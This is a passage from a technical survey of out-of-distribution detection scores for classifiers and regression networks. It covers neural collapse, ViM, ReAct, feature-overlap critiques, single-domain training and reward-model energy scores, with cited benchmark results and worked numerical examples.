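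The table sorts the scores by what they need apart from the encoder.

| Score | Class labels when fitting | Head's weights | Kept for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis and Mahalanobis++ | Yes | No | Class means, covariance |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Yes | No | The same, plus overall mean and covariance |
| MahaVar | Yes, with at least two classes | No | Class means, covariance |
| Mahalanobis with one overall mean | No | No | Overall mean and covariance |
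| Nearest neighbour | No | No | All training features |
| Cosine to class means | Yes | No | Class means |
| Cosine to the head's rows | No | Yes | Weight matrix |

Distance scores therefore differ in whether and how they depend on a classification head. Computing the cosine to the head's rows requires its weight matrix W. Scores that use class means need labelled training data but not a head. Nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis score with one overall mean need neither W nor labels, and depend on a head only if it was used to train the encoder.

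That last kind of dependence can still be strong. Müller and Hein's 44 networks include two versions of ResNet-50, one trained as an ordinary classifier and one with a supervised contrastive loss. FPR95 for nearest neighbours was 67.8% with the ordinary version and 47.0% with the contrastive one. For the plain Mahalanobis score, it rose from 49.5% to 95.5%, but scaling the contrastive features to unit length lowered it to 44.5%.

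## How training a classifier shapes the features these scores read

Training a classifier tends to gather the features of each class into a tight cluster, which makes the distance to a class mean useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. But the encoder also discards much of the information that doesn't help separate the classes, and no score computed from the features can recover it. How much the encoder keeps depends heavily on the training data, and a network trained to distinguish a thousand varied classes keeps far more than one trained on three.

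### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies practically every training image correctly. The error can't fall any further, but the cross-entropy loss can, and the features keep changing. They found that the features and the head approach a simple geometric arrangement, which they named neural collapse. If μ_k is the mean of the features in class k and μ₀ is the mean over all classes, the arrangement has four parts:

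1. The features of each class gather at μ_k, so the covariance within classes goes to zero.
2. The vectors μ_k − μ₀ become equally long, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1), which is the widest equal spacing possible for K classes.
3. The rows of the head's weight matrix become proportional to these vectors.
4. The predicted class becomes the one whose mean is nearest in ordinary distance.

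Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. For each combination of dataset and network type, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and analysed the network with the lowest final test error. All four patterns grew stronger as training went on.

The fourth part follows from the second and third. In a fully collapsed network, apart from a constant shared by all classes, the logits are

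z_k = a (μ_k − μ₀)ᵀ(h − μ₀)

where a is a positive number and h stands for the features h(x). If r is the common length of the vectors μ_k − μ₀, expanding the squared distance gives

‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h − μ₀‖² + r² − (2/a) z_k

The first two terms on the right are the same for every class, so the largest logit always belongs to the nearest mean.

Training past the first epoch with zero training error usually improved test accuracy slightly. The median gain by the last epoch was 0.35 percentage points, but on ImageNet, test accuracy fell by 1.0 point for the ResNet and 2.7 points for the DenseNet.

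### What collapse does for a distance, and what it discards

Tight clusters help a distance score because ID inputs lie close to a class mean, so features far from every mean stand out. In a collapsed network, the logits respond only to the K − 1 directions spanned by the class means, and the training features hardly vary in other directions. An OOD input with large values in those other directions is therefore easy to detect with a distance score but not with the logits.

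The NuSA score shows how much the feature directions that don't affect the logits can matter. It is the length of a feature vector's projection onto the directions that do affect the logits, divided by the vector's full length. Wang and colleagues computed it for BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet-1K, with photographs of textures as the OOD inputs. NuSA had an AUROC of 0.955, while the best score based on logits or probabilities reached 0.869.

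Collapse also makes energy depend only on the softmax probabilities when the classes are equally common, because the rows of the collapsed head then sum to zero.

However, none of the four parts describes where the features of an OOD input will lie. Papyan and colleagues studied only images of the training classes. If an unfamiliar object has the properties that distinguish class k from the others, its features can land at μ_k, and no distance will identify it as OOD. Differences in background, pose or lighting might have helped to distinguish the object, but this variation shrinks inside each cluster.

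If collapse were complete, the within-class covariance would be zero and have no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance could not be computed. Real networks do not collapse completely. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* notes that collapse often occurs on training images but not on test images. A covariance estimated from the training features can then be too small, which makes ordinary test images look distant.

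Researchers disagree about whether more collapse improves OOD detection. According to the same analysis, Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that stronger collapse improved detection but made the network less accurate on shifted data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) cites Haas and colleagues for the opposite result, that features close to collapse are worse for detection and that scaling them to unit length partly corrects this. Both findings could hold, because the effect depends on whether the OOD inputs differ from the training data in directions that training has kept.

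### ViM: turning a feature residual into a logit

ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data. Wang and colleagues compute it in five steps.

1. Subtract the origin o = −W⁺b from all features, so that the head no longer needs a bias.
2. Find the D directions in which the training features are largest, which are the leading eigenvectors of XᵀX, where the rows of X are the shifted training features. These directions form the principal space. Wang and colleagues used D = 1000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and D = 512 for the others.
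3. For a new input, remove the part of its features that lies in the principal space. The length of what remains is the residual.
4. Multiply the residual by a constant α to get a virtual logit. α is the average of the largest logit over a sample of training images, divided by their average residual.
5. Add the virtual logit to the K ordinary logits and apply the softmax. The probability of the extra class measures how likely the input is to be OOD.

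Without step 4, a residual much smaller than the logits would have practically no effect on the softmax. The formula for α makes the virtual logit as large, on average, as the largest ordinary logit. Wang and colleagues tried multiplying α by other factors, and none did better overall than 1.

Taking the log odds of the extra class and reversing the sign gives an equivalent score that is higher for ID inputs:

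S(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − α · residual(x)

ViM is therefore the negative energy minus a penalty for unusual features. In the example below, the three evenly spread class means are (2, 0, 0), (−1, 1.73, 0) and (−1, −1.73, 0). The head has these same vectors as its rows and no bias, and the principal space consists of the first two features. If the training inputs have an average largest logit of 4 and an average residual of 0.5, α is 8.

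| Features | Logits | Negative energy | Virtual logit | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0.5) | (4, −2, −2) | 4.00 | 4 | 0.00 |
| (2, 0, 2) | (4, −2, −2) | 4.00 | 16 | −12.00 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | 1.37 | 4 | −2.63 |

The energy score does not reflect the second input's unusual third feature. The third input has low logits but a typical residual, so the residual score does not detect it. ViM ranks both inputs below the first.

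Wang and colleagues tested BiT on four OOD datasets. These are AUROC values for two of them and the average across all four. iNaturalist contains photographs of species.

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.785 |
| Residual only | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.866 |
| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.909 |

Energy did better than the residual on iNaturalist and far worse on textures, and ViM beat both on each dataset. But ViM ranked only third on iNaturalist, whose images had the smallest average residual of the four datasets (4.65, versus 8.16 for textures). ViM adds little when an unfamiliar input lies inside the principal space. It also added little for a vision transformer pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K, where average AUROC was 0.962 for ViM, 0.960 for Mahalanobis and 0.949 for energy.

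Two later scores use neural collapse more directly. NeCo measures what share of the feature vector's length lies inside the principal space. NCI combines the feature vector's length with how closely it aligns with the weight vector of the predicted class.

### ReAct and ASH: changing the features before the head

*ReAct* relies on a different pattern. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the last features all have about the same average activation on ID images. On OOD images, the averages vary much more from feature to feature, and a few are very high. A few large activations can produce large logits, which lead to a confident prediction and a high energy score. ReAct limits these activations in four steps.

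1. Collect the last-layer features of ID images and find the value c that 90% of the activations fall below.
2. Replace every feature h_i of a new input with min(h_i, c).
3. Apply the unchanged head to the capped features.
4. Compute the negative energy, or another logit-based score, from the new logits.

Suppose all four of a class's weights are 1 and each feature is capped at c = 1.2. An ID input with features (1, 1, 1, 1) has a logit of 4 for this class, and capping doesn't change it. An OOD input with features (0, 0, 0.2, 5) has a higher logit of 5.2, which capping reduces to 1.4.

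The benefit depends on the cap. This table shows the ResNet-50's results with the energy score, averaged over four OOD datasets, and its accuracy when it also classifies with the capped features.

| Percentile used for c | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 58.4% | 0.862 | 75.1% |
| 99 | 44.6% | 0.905 | 75.1% |
| 95 | 35.4% | 0.924 | 74.8% |
| 90 | 31.4% | 0.930 | 73.8% |
| 80 | 41.5% | 0.895 | 71.9% |
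| 65 | 74.6% | 0.741 | 67.1% |

A cap that is too low also cuts off ordinary activations, which makes detection worse than with no cap. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of random noise, so they needed no real OOD images. The loss of accuracy is avoidable, because the original features can still be used to classify any input the detector accepts.

To explain why capping activations helps, ReAct's developers modelled each activation as a Gaussian variable with negative values set to zero. Under this model, capping lowers the average OOD activation more than the average ID activation when OOD activations are more variable and skewed towards high values. If a network's activations don't follow this pattern, there is no reason to expect an improvement. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell only from 35.6% to 32.9%. Wang and colleagues found that ReAct failed completely on RepVGG,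 a convolutional network. Capping only the top 1% of activations reduced average AUROC from 0.764 with plain energy to 0.491.

Like ReAct, ASH changes the last features before the head, but it sets the small activations to zero and rescales the rest.

### When OOD inputs have the same features as a training class

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures what an operator wants to know, which is whether an input came from a different distribution. Distance scores measure whether the input's features are unusual, and uncertainty scores measure whether its label is unclear. They looked for cases where the answers to these three questions differ.

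They first trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. With dogs as the OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. When they plotted the features along their two main directions, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats. The network only had to distinguish cats from two kinds of vehicle, so training didn't require it to learn features that separate cats from dogs.

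This example is deliberately hard, since cats are the only animals in the training set. To see whether networks trained on many classes have the same problem, Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. They used three OOD datasets, including ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K but show none of the 1,000 training classes. For each network and dataset, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to separate ID features from OOD features. Even with training examples of both, which an ordinary OOD score never gets, the probe couldn't cleanly separate ID features from those of the harder OOD datasets.

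Li and colleagues call the probe's remaining error irreducible and treat its AUROC as a stand-in for the best any feature-based score could do. It isn't a strict limit, because a distance score, for example, can separate a cluster from points that surround it on all sides, which a linear probe can't do. The experiment is still good evidence that the features of many OOD images overlap with those of ID images.

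A second source of error is the distance's use of feature directions that don't help separate ID from OOD inputs. Li and colleagues computed the principal components of the combined ID and OOD features and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed almost the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the linear probe.

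An operator can't make this choice without OOD examples, and the best choice for one dataset didn't carry over to others. With a small vision transformer, keeping the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but made it considerably worse on textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to solve the same problem using ID data alone. On ImageNet-OOD, they did better than the plain distance with ResNets, but about as well or worse with vision transformers.

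### Uncertain ID labels and confident mistakes

Scores based on uncertainty fail in two further ways. First, they can mistake ID inputs with unclear labels for OOD inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues used human annotations to find them. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other ID images. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, AUROC fell to about 0.6.

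Networks classify some OOD inputs confidently. In the texture dataset, logit-based scores did little better than chance on images labelled "striped". With both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, confidence on these images looked much the same as on ID images. In a smaller experiment, a network trained only on CIFAR-10 automobiles and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped completely with its confidence on real trucks.

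These cases are part of a wider pattern. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, entropy and energy each averaged above 60%.

The same problem occurs with text. Li and colleagues used a BART language model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96% accurate on its own test data. With similar sentence pairs taken from image captions as the OOD inputs, FPR95 was at least 95% for all four scores. With pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset, FPR95 was between 83% and 88% according to their results table, but above 92% according to their text.

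### Whether the usual remedies help

Li and colleagues also tested several changes that should make these scores more reliable.

Combining features and logits helps only when the two fail on different inputs. Adding the normalized MSP and Mahalanobis scores together improved detection of textures for some networks, but offered no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM didn't consistently beat MSP and Mahalanobis either, though it did better in its original tests.

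Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on a set of outliers, improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most kinds of unfamiliar objects, but not of handwritten digits. The network also learned to be uncertain about anything unusual, which reduced its accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance by more than 10%.

An extra "anything else" class is the most direct solution, but it requires representative examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to this class but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

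Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's weights that comes from limited training data. This uncertainty shrinks as ID data is added and would disappear with unlimited data, even though OOD inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian head to the features of a trained network and found that OOD detection got worse as they added ID data, until the head performed close to an ordinary one. Raina and Schmah's largest gains from Bayesian networks came with small training sets, which is consistent with this.

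Modelling only the density of the ID data can fall short, because the best detector also depends on where OOD inputs are common. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. Scoring with the true ID density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, since it gives −2 and 2 the same score. Moving the model's mean far below zero makes it fit the ID data badly but raises AUROC to about 0.92, because lower numbers now score as more familiar.

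They found something similar in a ResNet-50's features. As they gradually replaced the covariance in the Mahalanobis score with the identity matrix, which ignores the spread of the data, the class Gaussians fit the ID features less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

### How far the criticism goes

A score that measures something other than whether an input is OOD can still be useful if what it measures correlates with being OOD. Benchmarks test this correlation, and the results are often good. ViM, for example, reaches an AUROC of 0.962 on a pre-trained vision transformer, and Li and colleagues accept that such scores sometimes achieve reasonable results. Their argument matters most for inputs that benchmarks leave out, because training a classifier doesn't guarantee that the correlation will hold there.

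Richer pre-training also weakens the objection, because the features no longer come only from separating the ID classes. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of MSP was 83% with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels on a very large collection of images. The probe's irreducible error was still above 5% for this network, so the probe's AUROC was below 0.95. The best available score did worse than the probe, mostly because of irrelevant directions in the features. More data and larger networks therefore reduce the overlap between ID and OOD features, but an operator without OOD examples can't take full advantage of this.

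Some of the improvement may also come from pre-training on images similar to the OOD test images. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that MSP generally detected OOD images better in networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD than their accuracy alone would suggest. But ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on similar images.

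### Which score suits which features

If training determines what the features contain, the best score should depend on how the network was trained. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tests this with 22 scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet. It compares VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways, with a fine-tuned vision transformer. It groups the OOD datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's features. The paper reports the group of scores that statistical tests don't separate from the best one. It ranks scores by how often OOD inputs remain among the accepted ones as the threshold varies, and it excludes ID inputs that the network misclassified, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the AUROC values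 above.

| OOD inputs | Often among the best, VGG-13 | Often among the best, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM, pNML |

CTM compares the features with typical features of each class, fDBD measures how far they are from the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide uses nearby training features. Reconstruction error, like ViM's residual, measures the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data. The pNML score uses the classifier's probabilities.

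VGG-13 had collapsed much more than the vision transformer. One measure of collapse is the mismatch between the class means and the head's rows, which is zero when they are proportional. It was between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13 and between 0.85 and 1.27 for the vision transformer. This fits the table, since class means and boundaries should be more informative when the clusters are tight. Networks with similar collapse also tended to be similar in which scores did well, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. The correlations remained after controlling for the networks' performance on ID data, but they don't show that collapse causes the difference in which scores do well.

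An operator may be able to choose a score by measuring collapse on the training data, without any OOD images. In the analysis, a model fitted on VGG-13 networks used eight such measurements to predict which scores would be competitive. When applied to ResNet-18 networks, it produced shortlists of about eight scores. The shortlists reduced the average shortfall from the ideal score by 55% on near, 75% on middle and 80% on far OOD inputs, compared with always using CTM, the best single choice.

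Those percentages overstate the method's practical benefit, because they count only the best score on each shortlist, and an operator wouldn't know which one that is. A random shortlist of the same length also beats a single score when counted this way. For far inputs, the average shortfall was 2.57 with CTM, 1.43 with a random shortlist and 0.50 with the predicted one. The predicted shortlist therefore improves on a random one for closely related networks, but it did about as well as a random one on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned vision transformers.

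The same analysis tried removing the part of each feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features, which ViM measures, before computing a score. With the convolutional networks, removing it improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, but not by enough to put it among the best scores. Depending on the network, the directions that training has suppressed can contain evidence of an unusual input or mostly noise.

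### Classifiers trained on a single visual domain

The benchmarks in these comparisons mostly use varied photographs as training data, but many deployed classifiers are trained on only one kind of image, such as microscope slides or satellite pictures. Yang and colleagues show that ordinary training on such data discards much of the information that would reveal an image of a completely different kind.

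Every training image in such a dataset has the same general appearance, so appearance doesn't help predict the class. Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear encoder, two classes that differ along one direction, and a penalty on large weights. Keeping any other direction increases the penalty without improving the predictions, so training can remove it. If a new input differs from a training input only along a removed direction, the two have the same features.

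They measured this in deep networks using the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary. If the variance is spread evenly over m directions, the effective rank is m. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six classes of colon tissue its effective rank was 5.2. In six of eight single-domain datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. The two exceptions were datasets of rock and garbage photographs, where images of the same class differ a lot from each other.

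Yang and colleagues also prove that distance and logit scores become insensitive when both ID and OOD features lie almost entirely in the directions that separate the classes. This condition didn't hold completely in their networks. In 38 of 40 ordinary training runs, OOD features had a larger average component outside those directions than ID features did. This left a weak signal, and scores that can use it did better than the others, as the first column of the next table shows.

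Their remedy, teacher-guided training, takes information from a second network during training.

1. Pass each training image through DINOv2, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Remove from the teacher's features the directions that separate the class means, leaving mostly differences in style and appearance.
3. Train the classifier with cross-entropy as usual, but add a small extra head that predicts the direction of these remaining teacher features from the classifier's own.
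4. Discard the teacher and the extra head after training.

The table gives average FPR95 over the eight datasets. Yang and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of ID inputs flagged at the threshold that flags 95% of OOD inputs. "Other domain" means images of a different kind, and "same domain" means classes they held out from the training dataset.

| Score on a ResNet-50 | Other domain, ordinary | Other domain, guided | Same domain, ordinary | Same domain, guided |
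|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| Energy | 52.7% | 41.7% | 73.9% | 67.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| ViM | 26.4% | 15.7% | 70.1% | 60.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |

Guided training improved every score on average. It also raised the effective rank in 39 of 40 runs, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue. Classification accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, but it fell by 4.1 points on a dataset of yoga poses. New classes from the same domain remained hard to detect with every score.

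A Mahalanobis score computed directly from DINOv2's features had an FPR95 of only 1.1% on images from other domains. On new classes from the same domain, its FPR95 was 81.2%, worse than every score in the table. DINOv2 had never learned which differences separate the classes, so a new type of tissue looked much like the known ones. An operator with enough compute for a second network could use DINOv2 to detect images from other domains and the classifier's own features to detect new classes.

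Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the classes doesn't produce features that work well both on other domains and within the same domain. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 from 1.1% to 22.3% on other domains and lowered it only from 81.2% to 68.3% within the same domain. With guided fine-tuning, the rates were 21.5% and 64.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that guided fine-tuning helped less here because the teacher and the classifier started as the same network.

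Supervised contrastive training, which made nearest-neighbour distances much more effective in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, did not prevent the loss either. It raised the nearest-neighbour score's FPR95 from 35.0% to 44.4% on other domains, although it lowered the rate from 70.3% to 64.7% on new classes from the same domain. The contrastive objective has no classification head, but it still rewards the encoder for ignoring differences between images of the same class, and does not reward it for keeping what all the training images share.

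## What happens when the model predicts a number

A regression network predicts a number, such as a patient's age, and its head often has a single output. Softmax and energy scores are then meaningless because there are no classes to compare. One can still compute distances between features, but their performance on regression networks has varied widely. They detected altered X-rays well in one test but did little better than chance on crystals in another.

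### A single output

Let f(x) = wᵀh(x) + b be the network's only output, where w is the single row of the weight matrix. Treating f as a logit gives

p = exp(f) / exp(f) = 1

H = −1 · log 1 = 0

−E = log exp(f) = f

MSP and entropy are each constant across inputs, so they can't separate in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones. The maximum logit equals the model's single output f, and so does the negative energy at any temperature, because T log exp(f / T) = f. LogitGap is undefined because there is no other logit to subtract.

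The energy score's failure is the more dangerous one, because its values vary between inputs and look like those of a working score. If a network predicts age from a hand X-ray, the score equals the predicted age in years. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID X-rays would therefore flag the 5% of patients with the lowest predicted ages. If the network instead predicted the years remaining until age 20, which is the same information, the score would flag the patients with the highest predicted ages.

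Flagging predictions far from the median prediction instead would flag both the youngest and the oldest patients, and it could miss OOD inputs completely. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often converge towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is often close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input, which for squared error is the mean of the training targets. If every OOD X-ray received exactly the median predicted age, the energy score would have an AUROC of 0.5. The distance from the median would have an AUROC of 0, because it would be zero for every OOD X-ray and larger for the ID ones.

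Predicting several numbers doesn't give the softmax alternatives to compare either. A driving network might predict a speed of 2 metres per second and a steering angle of 0. A car always has both a speed and a steering angle, but a softmax over the two outputs treats them as alternatives and gives an MSP of 0.88. Expressing the same speed in kilometres per hour changes the outputs to 7.2 and 0, which raises the MSP to 0.999.

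### Two responses to one prompt

A reward model is a network with a single output that estimates how good a language model's response to a prompt is. Developers use such models to train language models and to check their responses. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, obtained a second number to compare by scoring two responses to the same prompt. If the rewards are r₀ and r₁, the negative energy is

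−E = log(exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

The energy score was chosen because it needs only the rewards. Distance scores need the reward model's internal features and training data, which its developer may not release.

LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model on summaries of English posts, then translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy as the share of summary pairs in which the model gave the higher reward to the summary people preferred.

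| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | – | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.631 | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.728 | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.771 | 60.2% |

AUROC was highest where accuracy had fallen the most, which is what an operator would want. A separate test used text with random words inserted, deleted or replaced. Detection improved as more words were changed, and the energy score did better than MSP.

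These results don't show that energy measures familiarity. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, with a loss that depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves this loss unchanged but shifts the energy. Ordinary training tends to keep a classifier's mean logit steady, but a reward model applies the same row of weights to two different feature vectors, so its mean reward can vary from prompt to prompt.

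For example, rewards of (2, 1) give a negative energy of 2.31, while rewards of (−1, −2) give −0.69. The MSP is 0.73 in both cases. The energy score would therefore flag two poor summaries of an ordinary post, much as it flags young patients. The translation test can't rule this out, because a reward model may give a low reward to a French summary of an English post. A comparison with bad English summaries would help separate poor quality from unfamiliarity. LeVine and colleagues also tested only one reward model.

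### Predicted variance and disagreement

Some regression networks predict a variance σ²(x) along with the mean μ(x). During training, each example with target y contributes the following loss, up to a constant:

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

For a given μ, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error on similar inputs, so the predicted variance estimates the noise in the target. If X-rays of one sort are hard to date precisely, σ² should be large for them even when the training set contains thousands of them. For an input unlike any in the training set, the loss doesn't determine σ². The entropy of a Gaussian prediction, ½ log(2πeσ²), depends only on σ², so it measures the same noise.

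*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) also makes this distinction for quantile regression, which predicts the lower and upper ends of an interval. Neither method captures uncertainty about the network's parameters. Basic conformal prediction is even less useful for ranking inputs because it uses the network's errors on held-out data to set a single interval width for every prediction.

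An ensemble adds information about the parameters because its members can disagree. With M members that each predict a mean and a variance, the combined variance is

σ̂² = (1 / M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ̂)² + (1 / M) Σ_m σ_m²

where μ̂ is the average of the means. The first term is the disagreement and corresponds to mutual information in a classifier. The second is the average predicted noise. Two members that predict ages of 8 and 12, each with a variance of 1, have a combined variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Two members that both predict 10 with a variance of 5 also have a combined variance of 5, but their disagreement is 0. For OOD detection, the disagreement alone is the more relevant quantity.

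Members of an ensemble can also agree on OOD inputs. They learn from the same targets, so if their predictions move towards the best constant as inputs become less familiar, they approach roughly the same number and their disagreement shrinks.

Gustafsson and colleagues tested ten methods for predicting intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They used eight image datasets, most of them with real photographs or medical scans. In one test with synthetic microscope images, the networks trained on images with 50 to 150 cells and then had to count the cells in images with 1 to 200. In another, they trained on the volume of the heart's left ventricle at the end of a contraction and then had to predict its larger volume just before a contraction. The intervals were well calibrated on data without a shift. On many of the shifted datasets, every method was highly overconfident,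 meaning that its intervals contained the true value much less than 90% of the time.

Two of the methods let the network decline to predict when an input's features had low density or were far from their nearest training neighbours. They did well compared with the others but were still overconfident in many cases. This test measures how reliable the intervals are on accepted inputs, so it doesn't give an AUROC for detecting OOD inputs.

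*Density-Regression* (2024) makes the predicted distribution itself depend on the density of the input's features, so that uncertainty grows as the features move away from the training data. The method changes how the network is trained, so it isn't a post-hoc score.

### Which scores a regression network can use

The table shows what each score needs and what happens with a single numerical output.

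| Score | What it needs | With one numerical output |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, entropy, ODIN | Competing outputs | Constant |
| Energy, maximum logit | Logits | Equals the prediction |
| LogitGap | At least two logits | Undefined |
| Predicted variance | An extra output and a suitable loss | Defined, but measures noise in the target |
| Ensemble or dropout disagreement | Several predictions per input | Defined |
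| ViM | Logits and training features | Only the feature residual is usable |
| Mahalanobis with class means | Class labels | Undefined |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Class labels | Undefined |
| Mahalanobis with one overall mean | Training features | Defined |
| Mahalanobis with cluster means | Training features | Defined |
| Nearest neighbour, cosine to training features | Training features | Defined |

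Treating the whole training set as one class makes the relative Mahalanobis distance 0 for every input, because the class distance and the background distance are then identical. Dividing the training features into clusters lets the two distances differ, but the clusters may not correspond to anything meaningful.

"Defined" means only that one can compute the score. Whether the result separates ID from OOD inputs depends on the features.

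### Features that follow the target

Regression has its own form of neural collapse. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) studied networks that predict n numbers from features with many more dimensions. As training continues, the features approach the n-dimensional subspace spanned by their n main directions of variation. The rows of the head's weight matrix W span the same subspace.

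The covariance matrix Σ of the targets determines how the rows of W are arranged. W Wᵀ becomes proportional to Σ^½ − γ^½ I, where I is the identity matrix and γ is a positive constant below the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If the targets are uncorrelated, the rows are at right angles to each other.

Andriopoulos and colleagues found this pattern in all six of their datasets. Three recorded the movements of simulated robots, two contained images from a driving simulator, and one had about 25,000 photographs of faces labelled with ages. The collapse didn't occur without weight decay, but a small amount was enough to produce it. A simplified mathematical model that treats the features as free variables gives the same result.

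With one target, the subspace is a line in the direction of w. The features of a collapsed regression network spread along this line in the order of the predicted numbers, and they may leave no gaps if the targets are continuous. In a collapsed classifier, features form separate clusters, with empty space between them where an OOD input may land.

If all the features lay exactly on this line, the prediction would determine the position of each input. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean would be

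D(x) = (f(x) − f̄)² / Var(f)

where f̄ and Var(f) are the mean and variance of the predictions on the training data. The distance would only measure how unusual the predicted age is. Any further evidence that an input is OOD has to come from features that leave the line.

Suppose an encoder has two features and the first equals the predicted age. In the training data, the first feature has a mean of 10 and a variance of 25, and the second has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01.

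| Input | Features | Predicted age | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, average age | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| ID, older patient | (19, 0) | 19 | 3.24 |
| OOD, off the line | (10, 1) | 10 | 100 |
| OOD, on the line | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |

The distance easily detects the OOD input that leaves the line, even though the model's prediction for it is ordinary, but gives the other OOD input the best possible score. Scaling features to unit length moves all points on the line that are on the same side of the origin to a single point, so only a change of direction can then reveal an OOD input.

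A fully collapsed classifier with ten classes keeps nine directions of variation in its features, while a regression network with one target keeps one. The regression network is therefore less likely to preserve whatever distinguishes an unfamiliar input. But real networks don't collapse completely, and small variations outside that one direction may still contain useful information.

Reading an earlier layer may not avoid the problem. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) finds the same kind of collapse below the last layer, and that the collapsed features preserve the covariance structure of the targets. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) finds that collapse can also worsen predictions on new data. In collapsed networks, the features typically had a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets, meaning roughly that they varied in too few independent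 ways to reproduce the targets.

### Clusters in place of classes

*Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, by Dua, Yang and colleagues, introduces TAPUDD, a five-step method that adapts the Mahalanobis score to networks without class labels.

1. Compute the features of all training inputs.
2. Divide them into K clusters by fitting a mixture of K Gaussians.
3. Compute a mean and a separate covariance for each cluster.
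4. For a new input, find the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any cluster and reverse its sign.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for different values of K, and average the scores.

Averaging over every K from 1 to 10, plus 16 and 32, avoids having to choose K, since the best value differed between datasets and tasks. With K = 1, the score is the Mahalanobis score with one overall mean.

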